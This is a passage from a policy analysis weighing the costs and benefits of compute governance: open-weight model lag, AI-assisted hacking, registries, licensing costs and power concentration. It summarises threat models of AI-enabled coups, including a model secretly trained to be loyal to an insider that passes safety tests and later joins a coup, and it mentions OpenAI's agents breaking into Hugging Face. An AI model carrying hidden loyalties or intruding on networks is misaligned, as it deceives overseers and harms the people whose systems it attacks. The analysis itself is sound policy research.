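Compute rules could lengthen the wait. Suppose that customer checks and export controls limited the follower with $14 million to a hundredth of the leader's computing. Cheaper chips would no longer help it, so it would have to wait for algorithms to become 100 times as efficient. That would take about 4.5 years if efficiency grew 2.8 times a year, so the rules would add almost three years to the wait.

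This calculation assumes that the follower can use only models it trains itself, but in practice it can also download models that others have released. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that releasing a model's parameters spreads its abilities completely and irreversibly. A rule that holds back one follower achieves very little if another developer releases a similar model six months later.

Developers with less computing power also seem to catch up faster than the formula predicts. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and GPT-5 scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and, by Epoch's estimates, took about one-eleventh of the computing. Algorithms improving 2.8 times a year would take 2.4 years to make up that difference. Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative,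 so the real ratio may be smaller. Models may also do better on public tests than in ordinary use, and some developers train theirs on the outputs of stronger ones. If a developer can match a leader's results by training on its outputs, limiting the developer's chips delays it by less than the formula suggests.

### How long the head start lasts

Epoch measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones from January to May 2026. For each day, it found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

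The true gap between open-weight and closed models is probably longer than public tests indicate, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes hold back their strongest closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

For hacking, AISI found that open-weight models in 2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch's later *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Barry) found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. It isn't clear whether the gap is closing, but it is under a year in all these estimates.

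Firefox shows what defenders can do with a head start of this length. Mozilla, which makes the browser, got early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. About six months later, by late October, researchers had used GLM-5.3, a weaker model, to turn Firefox fixes that were public but not yet in users' browsers into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

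The October result also shows a weakness in publishing software fixes, because each fix reveals to attackers where the hole was. Anthropic found that its models could turn published fixes into attacks, so organisations have to install the fixes faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises dealing with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

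Many organisations are much slower than that. Suppose half of the computers still exposed to a flaw get the fix each month. After a head start of four months, 6% would still be exposed, and after seven months less than 1%. But if it takes a year to fix half of them, which is plausible for old hospital equipment, 79% would still be exposed after four months and 67% after seven. Even a two-year delay would leave a quarter exposed, so the slowest organisations would need a delay of several years.

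A weaker model can also partly make up the gap by trying more often. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished one attempt in ten, while the best closed models finished six or seven in ten (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). If attempts are independent, Kimi K3 has a 90% chance of finishing at least once in 22 attempts. At GLM-5.2's price, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. The simulated network had no active defenders, though, and a real company might notice the failed attempts.

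None of these figures covers weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. A head start may also help defenders less in biology, because people can't be patched against a new toxin the way software can be patched against an attack. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for an agent designed with a weaker one. They suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would work whichever model the attacker used.

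Compute rules can therefore reveal and delay large efforts to train dangerous models, especially by groups that can't copy or download someone else's. They do little against small users of models that are already public. Someone who expects alignment to be easy should count only the benefit from revealing and delaying large efforts in M, the harm that working tools would avoid in the easy case. That probably leaves M well short of the 20 needed to break even.

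### Could the rules limit large-scale misuse?

Breaking into thousands of networks takes much more computing than breaking into a single company. Heelan (2026) argues in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that the number of tokens a state or group can process, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit how many attacks it can carry out. If so, limiting an attacker's chips would limit the damage even if the attacker already had the AI model.

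Setting the limit is difficult. The American rule of November 2026 lets a customer with a Chinese parent company rent about 758 H100s without anyone needing a licence. At 23 chip-hours per attempt, that is enough for about 790 attempts a day. A limit of 76 chips would still allow 79 a day and would cover a great many ordinary businesses. An attacker could also avoid renting chips by buying tokens from a company that hosts open-weight models, so customer checks would have to cover companies that sell access to models as well as those that rent out hardware.

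Providers could instead look for suspicious behaviour, such as a new customer's machines probing thousands of other companies' networks. This has little to do with how many chips the customer uses, and a small attacker can avoid it by running a model on its own hardware. Many attackers can do this because models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the leading models of a year or less before, according to a 2025 Epoch analysis.

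Limits on large-scale use could still be useful against states and big criminal groups. They would slow a campaign that relied on rented chips and give investigators records to search after an attack. But they would limit the number of attacks without stopping an attacker who needs only one to succeed.

### Could governments act before a model's release?

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz suggest that governments may sometimes want to "buy time", including by limiting irresponsible groups' access to compute. They also want leading developers to warn governments about dangerous abilities before those abilities spread. A reporting threshold could help officials find those developers and ask for tests before release.

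To prevent a release, though, officials would need a separate legal power over the right companies. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are all Chinese, so American or European officials could restrict how domestic companies use their models but couldn't stop the Chinese companies from publishing them. A compute threshold is also a poor way to find these models because they need relatively little compute. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so close to the EU's threshold that a small error in the estimate could change which side it falls on.

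Some developers delay releases voluntarily. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks might be enough to find and fix some serious flaws, but defenders already get months of warning from closed models.

### Does restricting access weaken defence?

Defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

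Gomes makes a broader argument against restricting open-weight models. Most countries can't train leading models, but they can adapt open-weight ones to local needs without depending on a foreign cloud company. If governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, informal channels and providers outside Western regulation, where officials can see less of what they do. Gomes would rather build safeguards into the hardware that runs the models, though doing so would be slow.

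Both sides can cite the events of October 2026. Lambert (2026) reports in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that people called the month "Black October" after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, and treats it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thinks reports of overstretched emergency response teams look like "the system working", since more people were trying to repair the internet.

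Delangue's argument is mostly about whether developers should publish their models, which registries and reporting thresholds don't determine. It would also apply to a limit on computing that covered security teams. An attacker may need only one flaw, but a company that wants to find all its own flaws has to examine everything it runs, so it may need more computing than its attackers. Mozilla and other defenders would need exemptions, and officials would have to keep attackers from getting them.

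## Whether the tools spread power or concentrate it

If alignment is easy, some of the people who control powerful AI systems may want to use them to rule. Compute governance might stop a small group from using AI to take over a country, or it might give such a group another way to do it. Which is more likely matters a lot, because protection against misuse probably won't bring M to the 20 needed for the tools to break even in the easy case. Most of the rest would have to come from preventing takeovers.

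### Who has the compute now

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to around 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Most of that compute came from chips Google designed itself.

| Owner | Share of the world's AI compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | about 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | about 46% |
| Chinese companies | just over 5% |
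| Everyone else | about 24% |

The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train the best-known models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all their computing from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five largest frontier developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

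| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five together used about 6.1 million, roughly a third of the 17.1 million in the world according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The rest went to other uses, such as advertising and product recommendations, and to other companies. But the leaders' share may be growing. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

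Most of this compute is under American jurisdiction. The United States held about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China held 15%, according to Epoch AI. China's 15% is three times its share in the ownership table, but the dates and data differ, and the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data but counts electricity instead of operations, which puts China's share at about 11%. The share is probably higher by this measure because Chinese companies' chips do less computing per watt. China is unlikely to catch up soon with its own chips. Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

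It is harder to say whether ownership is still becoming more concentrated. The five big American companies' share rose by eight percentage points in under two years. But smaller cloud companies and AI laboratories accounted for 44% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in its latest quarter ($47.5 billion of $107.6 billion), according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). Those sales make the market look more open than it is, because the biggest companies also make chips for themselves.

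### From controlling AI to controlling a country

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought warn that AI could let one person or a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. A dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse to take part. If AI systems could do those jobs, the people seizing power would not need anybody else's support.

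"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the model might pass its safety tests, go into military use and later take part in a coup. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to build up power until they could take over.

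Compute matters most for exclusive access, since it determines how many copies of a system someone can run. If holding a trillion-parameter model in memory takes about 13 H100s, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run over 130,000 copies, each handling many conversations at once. A rival with an equally good model and a hundredth of the chips could have run just over 1,300.

Most of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues recommend don't involve chips. They want AI companies to write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several outside parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Compute governance could help officials identify which projects are large enough to supervise.

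### How the tools could help

A registry and customer checks could expose a large unannounced project. If a defence contractor or a billionaire quietly bought 100,000 chips, the registry would show the purchases, and the lack of a matching product would raise questions.

These tools would be much less useful against insiders at a company with a large, legitimate stock of chips. A faction at OpenAI that diverted 5% of the company's computing would have had about 87,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. That is more than enough for two training runs of 10²⁶ operations every 90 days, and the registry would look the same. Detecting the faction would take logs of what the chips were doing, or people inside the company willing to report it. A reporting threshold would also miss a group that trained nothing but ran far more copies of an existing model than others knew.

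A government could also change who gets compute. Sastry and colleagues list redistributing AI development across and within countries as a possible use of compute governance. A legislature might, for example, cap any one project at 10% of the world's AI compute. The cap would have to apply to use rather than ownership, since Google rents out part of what it owns and OpenAI owns almost nothing. Given a world total of 17.1 million, Epoch's middle estimate of OpenAI's share is just above 10%, with a range of 7% to 13%. Outside estimates are too imprecise to enforce such a cap, so it would need registry records and customer checks.

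Competition law offers a milder way to spread access. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 61% of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, according to ABC Color's *El gasto mundial en servicios en la nube crece un 55 %* (2026). Asad Ramzan Ali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator compares them to the railroads that once carried 90% of America's coal, whose prices the states and Congress eventually regulated. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, he suggests requiring cloud companies to treat customers equally and, if necessary, splitting their cloud business from their AI business. Neither measure requires tracking chips or having the power to halt training, so a legislator worried mainly about corporate power could start there.

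Plan A claims that its proposal would reduce concentration too. If companies had to publish their algorithms, anyone with enough money could buy compute and train a frontier model, and AI might become an industry like car making, with many producers in many countries. Outsiders could also inspect the training code for signs of a secret loyalty. But if everybody had the same algorithms, chips would be the scarce input, and five companies own most of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would also have the US and Chinese governments tell chip factories to supply only licensed customers. Power might then spread among companies while the two governments gained a great deal of it. Friedman points out that the two sides would still have to agree on who sets the capability thresholds and who inspects infrastructure linked to the military.

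### How the tools could make things worse

Requiring a licence to train large models or buy many chips tends to protect the companies that already have one. Suppose the lawyers, tests and paperwork cost $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 5% of the budget for a start-up with $100 million to spend. The delay could hurt the start-up more than the expense. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months on public tests, so a newcomer that waited six months for approval could fall behind by more than that.

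How much this matters depends on how much compute a training run can use before it needs a licence. Renting the chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, so a $5 million licence would add less than 4% and compute would remain the main barrier. For a run of 10²⁴ operations, the chips cost about $1.4 million, and the licence would cost more than three times as much. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note that people who prefer to regulate the uses of AI object to burdensome licensing of models, while supporters of regulating models reply that rules on models burden developers rather than users.

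Customer checks can favour incumbents too, because several cloud companies compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents computing to Anthropic and also trains its own Gemini models. A strict rule would require Google to question Anthropic about its work and would give Google a legal reason to suspend the service. To prevent this, the law could let customers send sensitive answers straight to the regulator and forbid cloud staff to share anything they learn about customers with the company's own AI developers.

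In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They think such policies are infeasible and would reduce competition and leave a few companies in control, so that a single failure could affect everybody. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and they prefer to strengthen defences throughout society.

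This is a good argument against licences that keep newcomers out, but a weaker one against a registry, which doesn't stop anyone from buying a chip. TSMC is already a chokepoint, so governments are partly choosing who may use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance depends on gradual change. If one project suddenly got far ahead, as Davidson and colleagues fear, spreading defences widely might take too long.

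The power to halt chips is the most worrying part. An official who wanted to help one company or faction could keep renewing its permits and let everyone else's lapse, without seizing anything. The law would then have created the exclusive access that makes a coup possible. Sastry and colleagues list related dangers, including companies that capture the regulator, hackers who take over a remote shutdown system, and governments that use central control to suppress dissent.

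They recommend several safeguards. Ordinary computers would be exempt, officials would review the controls at least once a year, and advance restrictions would apply only to harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. The regulator would have to consult the public on its rules, protect whistleblowers, publish reports, accept review by the courts, and have internal inspectors and consumer advocates. Some of these safeguards work only if officials can't dismiss the people who check on them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside US government departments, in one evening.

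### Who can see, who can stop, and who can overrule them

One can judge any design by asking who sees what developers are doing, who can stop them, and who can overrule the people who can stop them, then comparing the answers with those under the present arrangement.

| Design | Who can see | Who can stop | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new tools | The developer, and its cloud provider in part | The developer's executives or its cloud provider | The board; courts, usually afterwards |
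| Single US agency | The agency and the White House | The agency, on the president's orders | Congress; courts in a few cases |
| Regulator with court review | The regulator, judges and a committee of legislators | The regulator for two weeks, then only a judge | Higher courts; the legislature |
| Multinational body | Inspectors from several countries | Several key holders acting together | Key holders who refuse; governments that withdraw |

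The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the obvious candidate for a single US agency to govern compute, and it could act quickly. It would be a good defence against a coup by company insiders, provided its officials found out in time. But it would help a president who wanted to stay in office illegally, because the president can dismiss its head and order it to deny chips to opponents. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies in court, so a company that lost its licence could argue little more than that BIS had violated the constitution or exceeded its powers. Congress could pass a new law, but the president could veto it.

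Suppose a regulator can halt a training run for 14 days, after which the run may resume unless a judge has extended the order. A company with a four-month lead would lose about a ninth of it to a wrongful halt, which is annoying but probably not decisive. Judges would need technical advisers and permission to see secret evidence. Court review is weaker against favouritism, because courts hear from companies that the regulator has stopped, but rarely from anyone about a company it has chosen to ignore. If the regulator never inspected the president's favourite laboratory, there might be nobody with both the information and the legal right to complain. Legislators could partly fix this by giving competitors and whistleblowers the right to sue, and by letting an opposition-led committee see the same records as the regulator.

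**A multinational body with several key holders.** Splitting control can block a justified halt as well as an abusive one. In the earlier example, each of five independent key holders had a 10% chance of supporting abuse. Suppose that each also has an 80% chance of supporting a justified halt:

| Keys needed | Chance that an abusive halt succeeds | Chance that a justified halt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
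| 1 | 41% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 8% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

On these numbers, three keys out of five is a good compromise. But if three of the holders answer to the same president, the chance of an abusive halt goes back up to 10%, as if there were only one key. Foreign key holders are valuable because no single government can dismiss them all. But they have their own interests, and voters in a country whose data centres were shut down could do little except press their government to withdraw. The calculation covers only abusive halts. A group with enough keys could also let its own forbidden project continue, so the inspectors' reports should go to every member government, including those without keys.

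### When the benefit outweighs the new power

To put this on the same scale as the worked example, suppose that working tools would lower the chance of disaster by 25 percentage points if alignment is hard. Since H is 100, the disaster must then be a loss of 400 units. If a lasting dictatorship would be equally bad, M would rise by 4 for each percentage point the tools took off its probability. If protection against misuse supplied 5 units, the tools would have to make a dictatorship nearly four percentage points less likely for M to reach 20. Someone who thinks the total risk of dictatorship is 2% would therefore put M below 20.

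The tools can also add to the risk. The worked example subtracted 2 units for abuse, which corresponds to a 0.5% chance that the tools help bring about a lasting dictatorship. At 2%, it would subtract 8 units, and the overall value would fall from +4.25 to −1.75. The formula also counts the benefit only a quarter of the time, when governments have working tools and use them, but it counts the abuse in full. To break even on the risk of dictatorship, working tools would therefore have to remove four points of risk for every point they added. That ratio is probably too harsh, since nobody can abuse tools that a government has repealed or never built.

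The answer therefore depends heavily on whether company insiders or government leaders are the greater danger. Companies have the chips and the models, while governments have the army, the police and the legal power to demand access to both. Someone who mainly fears a chief executive should welcome an agency with a switch, but someone who mainly fears a president should oppose one unless courts or foreign key holders can block the switch's use. That person may reasonably think the present arrangement, with several competing companies and no switch, is safer.

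It matters just as much whether a tool lets officials monitor computing or halt it. A registry whose totals go to the legislature and the courts as well as the executive gives nobody much new power, and makes it harder for anyone, including the executive, to build up computing in secret. It is probably a small net benefit even for someone who distrusts the government. A power to halt chips could bring a larger benefit or a much larger loss. Legislators who create that power should first make sure that the people who can overrule its use don't owe their jobs to the people who would use it.

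## What the tools cost if they prove unnecessary

The worked example set the premium, C, at 3 units as an illustration. In practice, the premium would be the cost to governments and companies of staff time, equipment, inspectors and lost business. US agencies have estimated the cost of several rules like those that advocates want. These estimates are useful for judging the cost of paperwork, but they leave out most of the cost of licensing.

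### Reports and customer checks

In September 2024, BIS proposed quarterly reports on large AI projects. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2024), an American company would have had to tell BIS about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any very large cluster, that it planned for the next six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions about security, safety tests and who owned the model's parameters. BIS expected this to take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, and estimated that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds.

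BIS didn't convert the hours into dollars, but another Commerce Department proposal that January (Federal Register, 2024) uses hourly rates of $118 for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer, including benefits and overheads. At those rates, the reports would cost between $590,000 and $785,000 a year, or at most about $52,000 each if 15 companies shared the work equally. AI engineers earn more, but even at $500 an hour the total would be $2.5 million, less than 2% of the cost of renting chips for one training run at the threshold.

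ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, objects in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that the reports could burden open-source projects disproportionately, because they don't fit ordinary ideas of who owns a model. The objection matters little while a training run at the threshold costs $140 million, but it will matter more as chips get cheaper. Analysts expect more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. If each belonged to a different company, and each company spent the hours per company that BIS assumed in its estimate for 15 companies, the reports would cost about $10 million a year.

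The cost of customer checks is harder to estimate. The Commerce Department projected that its January 2024 proposal, which covered cloud providers' foreign customers, would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The low figure is based on 25 affected core companies, 20 of which act. The high figure is based on 1,837 companies because it includes firms that resell cloud services. Neither figure includes costs to foreign resellers, and the department said it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits.

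Under the high estimate, each company checks 1,000 new accounts a year and spends about 20 minutes on each. These 1.8 million checks would cost $71.5 million. Revising the checking procedures would cost slightly more, $72.8 million, because the department assumed three revisions a year.

A rule that covered only very large rentals would cost much less, even with far more thorough checks. If there were 1,000 such customers, and checking each one took 40 hours of a manager's time and ten of a lawyer's, the total would be about $6.3 million. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended similar restraint in its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*. It wanted BIS to start with customer identification alone, leave the monitoring of AI training for later, and work with providers to keep the burden down.

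In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF doubted that the benefits justified even customer identification, since the government had published little about the threat. That objection is reasonable for a rule covering 1.8 million accounts but weaker for one covering 1,000, which would cost much less.

### Equipment and inspectors

Supporters of delay-based location checks estimate that the checks would cost at most about $12.5 million a year, so a cautious buyer might double that figure.

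Inspectors would probably cost more. Shavit's estimated 232 inspectors would cost about $58 million a year if each cost $250,000, including travel and support. That is small for a national government but large for BIS, whose entire budget was about $191 million in fiscal year 2024. If BIS had to pay for the inspectors out of its existing budget, it would have to cut spending on its current work by nearly a third.

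Guarantee processors would be much more expensive. Petrie and Aarne's design target is a cost increase of 1–2%. Nvidia's data-centre sales were running at about $430 billion a year in its latest quarter, so that increase would come to $4–9 billion a year, and other chipmakers' products would add to it.

### Why licensing costs so much more

BIS's estimates make the burden of licensing look very small. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) predicted 375 more licence applications and 1,704 other submissions a year, adding 385 hours of work. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which lets Nvidia apply to sell its H200 chip to China, predicted 100 more applications and 28.3 more hours. These figures are inconsistent, because BIS also estimates 29.7 minutes for each application, which would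 total 49.5 hours.

More importantly, BIS counts only the time spent on its forms. To apply under the H200 rule, a seller must show that the exports won't delay American customers' orders, list certain remote users, and have an independent American laboratory test a sample from every shipment. Collecting this evidence surely takes more than half an hour. BIS's estimate also leaves out the laboratory's fees, the wait for a decision and lost sales.

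Nvidia's accounts show how large the omitted costs can be. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of orders that quarter, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. Nvidia opposed the controls, so it had a reason to emphasise the damage. But the charge is more reliable than the forecast, because investors can sue a company that misstates its accounts.

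A 2024 staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that American suppliers lost $130 billion in market value when export controls cut them off from Chinese customers. This is the closest independent estimate, but it covers much more than AI chips. Like Nvidia's charge, the loss came from blocking sales, and requiring companies to report the same sales would have cost very little.

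A licence requirement can be expensive even if officials approve every application. Suppose buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil order $20 billion a year of AI chips that need a licence under the November 2026 rule, spread over 1,000 applications. These numbers are invented, as are the others in the licensing column below. Each application takes 100 hours of a lawyer's time. Each delivery arrives three months late, and the buyer would have earned 10% a year on the chips. 5% of the orders fall through, and the seller loses the 60 cents of profit it would have made on each dollar of those orders.

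| | Reports from 15 frontier developers | Licences for every covered sale in five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 5,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
| Paperwork | $0.8 million | $16 million |
| Delay | none | $500 million |
| Lost sales | none | up to $600 million |
| Total per year | $0.8 million | $0.5–1.1 billion |

The licence duty costs roughly 650 to 1,400 times as much as the reports. By BIS's method, at half an hour per application, it would cost about $78,000 a year, a tenth as much as the reports. A legislator comparing the official estimates would conclude that licensing was cheaper.

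Lost sales could be close to zero while chips are scarce, because the seller can find another buyer. Nvidia's losses on the H20 were so large partly because it had designed the chip for one market. If supply catches up with demand, sellers will lose revenue when a buyer turns to a supplier outside the scheme, and the chips that buyer gets will be missing from the registry. The lost revenue will raise C, and the missing chips will lower q, the chance that the tools will work.

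Some costs fall on companies not mentioned in any estimate. Holland & Knight expects the November rule to disrupt some chip designers in Israel immediately, because designers based there can't qualify as "authorized". Unless BIS has already approved a designer by name, the factories that make its advanced chips need a licence to ship them anywhere.

### Making a licence duty cheaper

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for most of the world. It exempted 18 allies and gave most other countries a default allowance of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s per country, enough for one and a half training runs of 10²⁶ operations every 90 days. BIS would have presumed approval up to the allowance and refused applications above it, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. One very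 large data centre could have used up a country's whole allowance.

According to Kelley Drye, the rule also offered approved American and allied companies a single authorisation to build data centres in most countries, provided they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the US and allied countries. Licensing a company once costs much less than licensing each of its purchases.

The November 2026 rule goes further by accepting reports instead of licences for American buyers and, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), for commercial recommender systems. BIS could extend this to other buyers by requiring notice of a sale and letting the shipment go ahead after ten days unless an official objects. In the example, a ten-day wait would cost about $55 million a year instead of $500 million. Officials could still stop a suspicious shipment,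 but they would need enough staff to read the notices promptly.

### Powers that outlast their reason

The proposed customer checks rested on a national emergency over cyberattacks that the US declared in 2015 and was still renewing in March 2024, as ITIF pointed out. The proposed training reports relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War. Agencies can also stretch an old power to cover something new, and the November rule appears to do this with rented computing, according to WilmerHale.

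The harm from officials abusing an old power belongs in A, so including it in the premium would count it twice. But an old power costs money even if nobody abuses it. Over 30 years, training reports would cost about $24 million, while the licence duty in the example would cost $15–33 billion. Expiry dates therefore save much more on licences than on reports.

BIS's reporting proposal did let a company stop filing, but only after it had confirmed for seven quarters in a row that it no longer had any large projects.

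### The cost of a false alarm

A government that can slow AI development will sometimes do so unnecessarily. If its evidence is right 80% of the time and there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard, it has a 24% chance of ordering a justified halt and a 14% chance of ordering a needless one, so more than a third of its halts would be mistakes.

The direct cost can be modest. A 14-day halt to a run of 10²⁶ operations would idle about 32,500 H100s, which would cost $22 million to rent for that time. The developer could recover some of that cost by using the chips to serve customers. In 2026, OpenAI accepted a 14-day pause on some of its training.

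Lost credibility may do more damage. In 1976, the US vaccinated over 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. AI officials could lose theirs even if a slowdown prevented a disaster, because the public wouldn't see what had been prevented.

Suppose one apparent false alarm lowers q from 0.25 to 0.15, because politicians won't risk another. The next generation of AI systems may still be hard to align, so the other numbers stay the same. The value of the tools then falls by 3.7 units, which is more than the premium in the original example. Governments could reduce this risk by starting with inspections or short halts, and by announcing in advance what evidence would end a halt. People might then see the end of a halt as a sign that the system works rather than as an embarrassment.

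### Putting the premium into the formula

Dollars have to be converted into the formula's units. The earlier estimate put the loss from a disaster at 400 units. If a disaster cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of the world's economic output, one unit would be worth $250 billion. If it cost $4 trillion, a unit would be worth $10 billion.

| Design | Cost over ten years | C if a disaster costs $100 trillion | C if a disaster costs $4 trillion |
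|---|---|---|---|
| Training reports, checks on large customers, location checks and inspectors | $0.8 billion | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| Customer checks on the widest official estimate | $1.7 billion | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| Licence duty in five countries | $5–11 billion | 0.02–0.04 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Guarantee processors in Nvidia's chips | $43–86 billion | 0.2–0.3 | 4.3–8.6 |

The original premium of 3 units was therefore much too high for most of these designs. With C close to zero, the worked example is worth about +7.2 instead of +4.25. In the easy case, the harm that working tools must avoid, M, falls from 20 to about 8, and almost all of that is needed to offset possible abuse. If protection against misuse supplies 5 of those units, the tools would have to cut the chance of a lasting dictatorship by about 0.75 percentage points instead of nearly four. People who are confident that alignment is easy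 thus have more reason to worry about who controls the tools than about what they cost.

The package in the first row can't stop a training run, so it shouldn't get credit for the full value of a slowdown. But even if a disaster would cost only $4 trillion, the package would pay for itself by lowering the probability of one by 0.02 percentage points. Customer checks are also affordable, even on the widest estimate, although the money would be better spent on examining large customers thoroughly.

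To justify its cost at the same stakes, the licence duty would have to lower the probability of disaster by between 1 in 770 and 1 in 360. A licence based on what a developer is training might achieve that. The present duty depends on where the buyer has its headquarters, which makes such a reduction much less plausible, so the case for it has to rest mainly on rivalry with China.

Guarantee processors are worth buying if a disaster would cost $100 trillion. If it would cost $4 trillion, their value in the worked example is about +3 if they add 1% to the cost of chips and −1.4 if they add 2%. A government could sensibly pay for complete prototypes, which would show what the processors cost, before requiring chipmakers to install them.

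## Relying on export controls built for rivalry with China

Most of the compute governance that the United States enforces comes from its rivalry with China. BIS inspects foreign data centres to look for chips on their way to Chinese companies, and Congress wants location checks mainly to stop smuggling. If governments could use the same records and inspectors for a slowdown, they would have much less to build.

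### Four years of controls

The US introduced its controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and presidents have since both tightened and loosened them. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have extended licensing to most of the world, but it was rescinded. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

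A January 2026 BIS rule put this into effect. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse a licence for such sales. Now it would review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, which included the H200 but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Shipments of any one product to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, and the Chinese buyer had to keep unauthorised remote users off the chips.

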